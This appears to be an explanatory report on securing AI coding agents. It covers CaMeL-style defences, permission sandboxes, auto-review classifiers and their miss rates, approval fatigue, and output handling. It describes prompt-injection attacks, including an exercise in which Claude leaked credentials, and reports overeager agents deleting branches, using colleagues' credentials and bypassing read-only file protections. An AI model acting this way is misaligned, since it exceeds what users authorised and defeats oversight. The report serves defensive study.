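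These four models also resisted every standard AgentDojo attack with no policy in force, so those attacks could not show whether the policies added protection. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by making ELBA's sub-agents carry out the injected instructions. Without policies, up to 42% of the injections succeeded. With policies, none of the 735 injections per model succeeded, but completed tasks fell from 494–558 to 294–351. A company that accepts this drop gets a firm guarantee, as long as the policy forbids the right actions.

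CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

### Agents that call other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their test, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator correctly kept the database text in a variable, but then inserted it into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. An injection in the database got the notification agent to send the details to an outsider as well.

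When CaMeL ran on each agent separately, the label recording where data came from was lost as the data passed from one agent to the next. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and preserving the label. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

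### Plans for screens and for code

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on it. The planner can't see the screen, so its program has to cover many things that might appear there. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen before every action.

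A fixed program prevents an attacker from adding actions, but false information can still make the agent take a harmful branch already in the program. For example, a planner may include a branch for closing a cookie notice, which an advertisement can exploit by imitating one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies do little to prevent it, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

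The failing test raises both problems. The privileged model would have to plan the repair before seeing the error, the source files or the result of its first attempt. It could write a loop in which the quarantined model reads the error and proposes an edit, and the tests run again. But the edit is code that will run in the next step, so an injected instruction could make it harmful without adding a tool call. CaMeL would limit what the agent does through its tools, but the sandbox would still have to contain the code.

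### Why labels spread

When an ordinary program adds two numbers, the result depends on those two numbers, so a label tracker knows which labels to attach. A language model combines everything in its prompt, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts affected a given output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore says that the output must for now carry the labels of every input. If the inputs have label sets *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the output has *L*₁ ∪ *L*₂ ∪ … ∪ *L*ₙ.

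Labels accumulate quickly in an ordinary agent loop, a problem researchers call label creep. Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with each request, so after the agent reads one untrusted web page, every later tool call counts as untrusted. A policy that forbids uploads based on untrusted data would then stop the agent from opening its pull request.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test how far the arrangement of agents could reduce the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. The simulated agents contained no language model, and each kept the most sensitive label it had met. With five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct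 connections, because the coordinator picked up sensitive labels from data it was only passing on.

More direct connections between agents reduced label creep, as did limiting sensitive tools to a few agents. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. None of these designs eliminated label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

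One approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested such a method on AgentDojo. The method removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3%. No attacks got past the integrity policy, but the method removed labels from a small part of the data involved in attacks. Such a mistake could let an attack through, so the method brings back some of the uncertainty that labels were meant to avoid.

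The other approach is to make deliberate exceptions. Declassification allows a particular release of secret data, such as sending private source code to the company's own repository. Endorsement lets software treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a quarantined model that sorts an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories. An attacker who controls the email can change the category but can't write a new instruction. With *n* categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ *n* bits, which is three bits for eight categories.

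In the coding example, the quarantined model could safely report which test failed by choosing from a list of the project's tests. It could not return a repair this way, because the agent can't choose useful new code from a short list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature on documentation could justify a less restrictive label, but warns that a signature identifies the author without showing that the content is safe.

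### Minimum permissions for the failing test

Most coding agents don't track labels, so the developer has to rely on narrow permissions that change as the task proceeds. The table lists the minimum permissions for each step, assuming the package is public and the tests don't need an outside service.

| Step | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and load the request | Harness reads the project and its accepted instructions | Harness contacts the model provider | Harness holds the model provider's login; commands have none |
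| 2. Run the tests | Read the project and programming tools; write temporary files | None | None |
| 3. Find and read source files | Read the project | None | None |
| 4. Edit the code | Write source and test files, but not agent settings or Git hooks | None | None |
| 5. Install the package | Write to the package folder inside the sandbox | Download from one package service; no uploads | None |
| 6. Run the tests again | As in step 2, plus read the package | None | None |
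| 7. Record and upload the change | Write Git's records, but not its hooks or settings | Upload to this repository only | Short-lived token for a new branch, which a proxy adds |
| 8. Open the pull request | None | The hosting site's pull request function | Short-lived token that can propose a change but not merge it, which a proxy adds |

The harness needs its connection to the model provider throughout, but the commands it runs don't need it. Current products only partly support this division. Codex's default sandbox makes all of Git's records read-only, so step 7 needs an exception, and a proxy that checks only domains can't restrict an upload to one repository. A developer could look at the change and then run steps 7 and 8 by hand outside the sandbox.

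The tests in step 6 run the new package's code, which may be malicious. Without network access or credentials, the code can't send anything out directly. But if it can write to the project, it could copy private information into a file there, and step 7 would upload that file to the repository the developer approved. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox prevents the worst of these leaks, as does uploading only the files the agent was supposed to change.

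## What model training, automated review and human approval add

Narrow permissions still leave an agent room to do harm. The coding agent has to be able to edit source files and open pull requests, and permissions can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. For the actions that permissions allow, developers rely on training the model to behave well, having a second model review its actions, and asking a person to approve them. These controls are probabilistic, meaning that each sometimes fails.

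### How often prompt injections succeed

Training changes what a model tends to do with everything it reads, including text from strangers. It doesn't add prompts for the user or a step before each command. But a company that deploys the model can't inspect the result of training the way it can inspect a firewall rule, so it has to rely on tests.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a single attempt in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%.

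The second figure is more useful when the attacker can easily try again, for example by planting text in many packages or web pages. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate is lower. Rounding could explain some of the difference, or the successes may have come from a few scenarios where the model was vulnerable, while it resisted every attempt in the others.

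Attacks succeed less often against newer models. The Decoder reports that on another Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 used a web browser. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. The tests differ too much to compare figures across them. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026).

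TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a coding agent, because it spends most of its time reading tool results.

### When the user gives the harmful instruction

Training gave almost no protection in the exercise where a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee. The harmful prompt looked like routine work, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

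This is so far from 0.1% because the model's defences compare an action with what the user wants. In an ordinary injection, a stranger's file contains instructions that differ from the user's request. Here the employee had supplied the instruction, so the action matched the request, and nothing in the conversation showed that the employee did not want to leak credentials. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

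A second model that judges actions by the user's request has the same weakness. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, by instructing the agent in the system prompt (the software's standing instructions) to propose particular tool calls. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call.

A rule that applies whatever the user wants can help. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer still has to recognise that a command is a leak, whereas file and network limits would have stopped the exercise without anyone having to recognise it.

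After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also do more than the user authorised when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log. One agent deleted branches from a shared repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Researchers call such actions overeager because the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.

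Rashidi cites a rate of up to 17.1% for these actions. The figure comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents harmless tasks in folders that contained traps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. The paper applied fixed rules to logs and file snapshots to determine whether each agent had fallen into a trap.

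For each of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts that were identical except that one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope statement | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

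In this table, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the 17.1% rate, reaching 27.7% on the full benchmark of 500 scenarios. The same model reached only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that tends to stop and ask before continuing. The harness therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model.

These figures don't measure rates in ordinary work, because Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that would tempt an agent and turned off the products' permission checks. When they also varied other features of the scenarios, removing the scope statement raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Their rules also produced some false alarms. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with about three-quarters of the verdicts that an agent had been overeager.

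Stating the authorized scope in a request takes little effort and seems to keep agents within it. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents each carried out 128 requests, first as originally written and then with the scope spelled out. The agents made changes outside the scope in 13, 54 and 24 tasks with the original wording, and in none when the scope was stated. Stating the scope also raised the share of tasks in which Claude Code reached the correct final state from 25% to 94%.

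A model can still act against its instructions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a model play the user from partway through, steering each session towards a situation where the agent might overstep. They tested three agents in three such situations, for 900 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around the protection on a read-only file, and Kimi K3 to start making changes when the user had only asked questions.

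Most runs were harmless, with about seven in ten getting the lowest possible score for overreach. More worryingly, after Lim and Neo added a rule to the project's instructions explicitly prohibiting models from bypassing file protections, Kimi K3 still did so in some runs, though two other models stopped completely. In the running example, a developer could reasonably write "change only the files needed for this test" in the request, but should also make the other files read-only.

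### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on some plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though sessions run from a script still started with manual approval.

Many actions never reach the second model. Claude Code allows read-only tools, as well as edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review those edits later in Git. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any earlier permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Those permissions would otherwise let the most dangerous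 commands skip the review.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward allowing a bad action, and tool results because they are the most likely place for an attacker's text. A separate check scans the tool results for injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

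If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier in this design can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. But Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the full transcript. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

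The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on tool calls from its own employees, on real overeager actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
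| Ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Without it, the classifier would block about one harmless action in twelve.

The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

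### What a 17% miss rate means over 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions that reach the classifier, and five of them are overeager. The figure of five is an assumption, and the other figures are Anthropic's.

- The classifier blocks 995 × 0.004, or about 4, of the harmless actions.
- It misses 5 × 0.17, or 0.85, of the overeager actions on average.
- If the misses are independent, it catches all five with probability 0.83⁵, or about 39%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 61%.

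So the developer would see about eight blocks, half of them false alarms, and an overeager action would still be more likely than not to get through.

The misses are probably not independent. When Anthropic examined them, the classifier had usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history. That remark stays in the conversation, so it could lead the classifier to approve several bad actions in a row.

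In the extreme case, all five actions depend on the same remark, and the classifier either catches them all or misses them all. The chance of at least one miss falls from 61% to 17%, but a failure lets through five harmful actions instead of one or two. The average number of misses is 0.85 either way.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. An agent that ignores this instruction can use the retry to look for a version the classifier will approve. To limit such attempts, Claude Code falls back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

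### A harder test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's goal was clear, but the requests left open which items the agent should change or how much damage a mistake could do. The benchmark had 128 prompts about routine operations work, such as deleting old branches and restarting services.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. Some of the unauthorised actions it let through were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check.

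The gap between 17% and 70.3% has several possible causes. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so they may have been more obviously wrong. In the independent test, a language model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an ambiguous request covers a given action. Both tests used small samples. A company whose staff often write short, vague requests should probably expect a rate worse than 17%.

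Anthropic has since improved the classifier. The safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

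### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Auto-review is narrower in scope, because Codex runs most commands inside its sandbox without any review. If the agent needs to do something the sandbox forbids, such as contacting a new website, it has to request an exception. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. Auto-review doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

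*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, leaving 720 that would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

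| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| What it receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

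The miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. The reviewers also receive different information. Auto-review can use tool results to check where a file name or job number came from, but those results may also contain an attacker's text. In tests with synthetic injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, it refused 99.3% of the bad actions. When the tests also included deletions and data tampering, it refused 90.2%, though the OpenAI researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

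Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that nobody should expect guarantees from this kind of system. Auto-review also can't catch harm inside the sandbox, because the agent doesn't need approval for actions the sandbox allows. For example, if the sandbox lets the agent delete the project's files, no reviewer will check the deletion.

### What reviewers add against prompt injection

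Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex. The company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions available in July 2026.

| | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For the Claude models, training had already stopped nearly every attack. Auto mode had almost nothing left to catch, so the result gives little evidence about its reviewer. In Codex, the rate fell by more than two-thirds, but the mode without a reviewer also has no sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of the drop.

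The attack designers optimised their text against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models compared. An attacker who could practise on the target would probably succeed more often. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. By May 2026, Anthropic had found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company says it noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launch, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

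To interrupt users less often, Anthropic first added a sandbox to Claude Code and let the agent work inside it mostly without asking for permission. This cut the number of approval prompts by 84%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If only five of 1,000 actions are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and nobody would conclude from this alone that it had stopped reading them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their time. (Some of those rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach and have nothing to do with safety.)

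Anthropic paid for a study of whether people pay attention to permission prompts. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most people approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh.

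The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer with a production database might be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the alternative. Even so, real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to match auto mode on commands like these.

In the same study, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes were independent of the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people.

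Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How experienced users supervise

Experienced users of Claude Code let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the overall direction of the work and step in when the agent goes wrong, rather than judging each command.

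This may be a better use of attention, because the purpose of a command is often clearer from what came before it than from the command itself. But it only works if the person is watching and can tell that something is wrong. Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

Other users bypass the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's data started in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had given Codex standing permission to run any command starting with "python", which allows almost anything. For these users, a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions still checks actions that would otherwise get no review. But Anthropic says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

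### Which actions should still stop for a person

Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Under a similar rule that OpenAI applies to its own developers, routine low-risk actions go ahead and higher-risk ones stop for review. But the reviewer can be Auto-review, which may approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it. In Codex, the agent's requests for permission to control another application on the computer's screen always go to the user.

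The default rules in auto mode are a useful list of high-risk actions. They cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security settings, running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review on shared systems. A company could use the same list to decide which actions need a person's approval, starting with the irreversible ones.

OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need approval. If the agent keeps asking to write to the same temporary folder, the administrator can add that folder to the sandbox. Removing such prompts leaves people with more attention for the rest.

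In the running example, auto mode might not interrupt the developer at all. Edits to the project skip the classifier, and the default rules allow installing packages the project already lists and uploading to the agent's working branch. If the agent chose a package the project doesn't list, the classifier would review it. The developer could reasonably ask to approve that choice personally, because it comes up once or twice in a task and a person can check who publishes the package and whether the project needs it.

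## Checking output before other systems use it

Permissions and reviewers determine which actions an agent may take. The results go to people and other programs, some of which execute their input as code. A designer therefore has to find out where each output goes.

### Listing the consumers

A designer can start by listing everything the agent can write or send, then tracing each item to whatever reads it. For each reader, the designer asks what language it interprets, with whose permissions, and when.

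| Consumer | What it interprets | Whose permissions | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Commands | The user's, unless a sandbox reduces them | At once |
| Database | Queries, usually in the language SQL | The application's database account | At once |
| Browser | HTML and JavaScript | The visitor's logged-in session | When someone opens the page |
| Package installer | Package names, and code inside the packages | Those of whoever runs the installer | At once, and again on each machine that installs the project |
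| Build system | Build files, which can contain commands | The developer's or the build server's | At the next build |
| Configuration reader, such as an editor or Git | Settings, some of which name programs to run | Usually the developer's | When the tool next opens the folder |
| Another agent | Ordinary language | That agent's own tools and credentials | When it picks up the work |
| Stored memory | Notes that a later session loads into its prompt | The later session's | Days or weeks later |
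| Human reviewer | Code and ordinary language | The reviewer's, perhaps including the right to merge | When they get to it |

Even when an agent only fixes a failing test, many other systems use its output. The test runner executes the edit within seconds, and production servers may execute it for years. If the agent adds a package to the project's dependency list, every colleague's installer will read that list. On many projects, opening a pull request also starts automated tests on a build server, which may hold secrets that the agent's sandbox does not.

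### Improper output handling

OWASP calls it improper output handling when an application passes a model's output to another component without checking it well enough. It distinguishes this from overreliance, which is about whether the output is accurate. An accurate product description can still break a web page if it contains stray HTML.

Anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence its output, so OWASP compares passing that output on unchecked to giving users indirect access to extra functions. In one of its scenarios, a chatbot passes its reply straight to an extension that also has administrative functions, which causes the extension to shut down for maintenance. The extension is then a confused deputy, a program led to misuse its privileges by someone who lacks them.

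OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends. What this involves depends on the consumer.

If the receiving system expects a fixed format, the developer can write a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values. A schema for a tool that comments on issues might require the issue number to be a whole number, limit the text to 2,000 characters, and reject any other field. It would catch a malformed request but not a comment on the wrong issue. The fewer values a schema allows, the less an attacker can do, so a list of five permitted actions is safer than a free-text field.

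Text inserted into another language needs encoding, which replaces the characters that have a special meaning there. In HTML, `<` opens a tag, so the application writes `&lt;` and the browser displays the character without interpreting it. In a web address, the same character becomes `%3C`. Encoding for one context gives no protection in another, so the application should encode text just before inserting it, when the destination is known. Text in email templates needs encoding too, since many mail programs display HTML.

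OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, a set of rules a website sends to the browser about which scripts may run. If a developer forgets to encode a field, the browser can still block a script that someone inserts in that field.

### A parameter and a whole query

Suppose a shop's support assistant looks up orders by surname. A model reads the customer's message and extracts the name, and the application inserts the name into a query. For a customer called O'Brien, the result is:

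```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

SQL uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. If a customer's surname starts with `O'`, the database therefore takes `O` as the whole surname and tries to read the rest as part of the command. The customer only gets an error, but an attacker could put something after the apostrophe that the database would accept as a command.

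A parameterised query has a placeholder where the name would go:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The application sends `O'Brien` as a value, separately from the command, so nothing in the value can change the command. If the model returned hostile SQL instead, the database would search for a customer with that text as a surname and find no match.

The placeholder protects the structure of the command but not the choice of value. If the model supplies the customer number for a query, it could supply another customer's number. The application should take that number from the customer's login session.

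Now suppose the shop lets staff ask questions in ordinary language and has the model write the whole query. Someone asks it to clear out old orders, and it produces:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
```

This is valid SQL that deletes every order, old or new. A placeholder can't help because the model wrote the command itself, so there is no value to separate from it. OWASP describes a similar case in which a user asks a chat feature to delete all the tables in a database, and it does.

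The protection has to come from permissions instead. The shop could run these queries under a read-only database account limited to the tables that staff need. It could also have programmers write twenty parameterised queries and let the model choose one and fill in the values. That is safer, but staff could only ask questions that the programmers had anticipated.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and became rare once developers had better default tools. He worries that prompt injection attacks will grow in the same way but not become rare afterward. Improper output handling is easier to fix, because the remedies for the older attacks work just as well on text from a model.

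### Why no checker can approve every program

No checker can read any program an agent writes and always determine correctly whether it is safe. This follows from a general result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property depends on what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

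Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. Take any program *P* that never touches files, and write a new program *Q* that runs *P* and then deletes a file. *Q* deletes a file if and only if *P* finishes, so we could find out whether *P* finishes by checking *Q*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

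The result also applies to a language model acting as the checker, however capable it becomes. But it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. Useful tools give up one of these properties. A type checker, which verifies, for example, that a program never uses text as a number, rejects some programs that would have worked, but it can guarantee that the programs it accepts don't contain that kind of mistake. A vulnerability scanner gives no such guarantee but finds many known problems.

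Developers can also avoid having to predict what a program will do. They can use a settings format that holds only names and numbers, which leaves no program to analyse, or run the program in a sandbox, which permits or refuses each action as it happens.

Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute for any of these, since most of the real-world lists in Rashidi's survey were fragile. David C similarly objects to filters that look for known malicious phrases in prompts, because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways.

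### Files that other programs trust later

A sandbox restricts a process but not how other programs use the files it writes. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that tools outside the sandbox trusted files that coding agents had written inside it.

One defence is to make configuration paths read-only for the agent, as Codex and Claude Code do for Git's hooks and their own settings.

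Whoever writes a list of protected paths has to know every path that needs protection. Each new editor extension or build tool may read another file, so the list can become outdated, as a list of forbidden commands can. A stricter design lists the paths the agent may write to and blocks the rest. In the failing test example, the agent might be allowed to write to the source folder, the test folder and the package list.

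The agent still has to edit some files that affect what other programs run, such as the package list in this task or perhaps a build file in another. The other defence is to treat every file the agent wrote as untrusted until someone has checked it, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

The developer should copy the change out of the sandbox as a patch (a list of the lines added and removed) and first check which files it touches. If the task was to fix a date calculation, a change to a build script needs an explanation. Until the developer has reviewed the patch, they should run the tests only inside the sandbox and avoid opening the agent's folder in an editor that runs project settings automatically. The build server should test a new pull request without production secrets.

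The check also has to cover the version that people eventually use. Rashidi describes a class of flaws in which an agent validates a file or web page and then acts after it has changed. In a study with 66 tasks built to measure these flaws, a combination of several defences only reduced their rate from 12% to 8%. Git allows a firmer solution for code because it identifies each version by a hash, a short string computed from the contents. A hosting site can therefore attach a colleague's approval to one version and cancel it if the agent uploads another.

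Stored memory needs different treatment because no encoding can make ordinary language harmless. If an agent summarises a hostile document and saves the summary, a later session may load it as though it were the agent's own knowledge. The harness should record where each note came from and treat it as no more trustworthy than its source. Users also need a way to read and delete the notes. Messages between agents pose the same problem, which multi-CaMeL addresses with separate channels for instructions and data.

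### How secure is generated code?

The last system that uses the output after a delay is the production system. This matters more as agents write more of the code. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code.

Estimates of how often generated code is insecure vary widely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early study by Pearce and colleagues, which found that about 40% of completions from the coding assistant Copilot were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two later results. In one, 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests. In the other, 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories contained at least one detectable weakness.

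These figures differ partly because test tasks often give the model a chance to make a security mistake, while many ordinary files do nothing that affects security. Analysis of finished files also finds only the weaknesses that the tool can detect.

The harshest result in Rashidi's survey comes from SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities from 41 open-source projects. Researchers paired five coding agents with five models, and the best combination produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. Rashidi concludes that the agents were wrong about security more often than they were right. But the remaining 76.2% includes code that didn't work, so the figure doesn't quite support that conclusion. The tasks are also harder than average because they came from places where vulnerabilities had occurred before.

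It isn't clear how much newer models help. *Securing AI-Generated Code* reports that newer and larger models did no better in the test with the 45% failure rate. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites other benchmarks in which newer models produced fewer vulnerabilities, though still a significant number.

### Copying old vulnerabilities

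Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy insecure code that is already in a project. They gave agents the same task in several versions of a repository, which differed only in how secure the related code was. If *R*⁺ is the version with secure related code and *R*⁻ the insecure one, the effect is

pass(*R*⁺) − pass(*R*⁻),

where pass is the share of attempts that produce working code with no vulnerability that the tests detect.

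They did this in two settings. In the first, agents wrote 96 small web applications, implementing each of 24 specifications in four frameworks, next to finished applications that they didn't need for the task. The researchers ran functional tests and real exploits against the results. In the second, the researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory error in a C or C++ project and asked the agent to fill the gap. They used 20 pairs of these tasks, from five widely used projects.

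Every agent wrote less secure code when the related code was insecure. In the C and C++ projects, the average gap was 35.4%, and for one agent it reached 49.0%. In the web applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by only 3.4% on average, but that figure is relative to having no neighbours, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35.4%. Agents also copied from secure neighbours, which made the new applications more secure.

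Agents copied more vulnerabilities when prompted to follow the existing style and fewer when prompted to be careful, but no prompt stopped the copying entirely. This is awkward for developers, who normally want new code to match a project's style.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asking an agent for a separate security review takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the figure doesn't measure how many false alarms a developer would have to read. Fixing the old vulnerabilities is a more lasting remedy, because agents may otherwise copy them into new code.

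### Packages that don't exist

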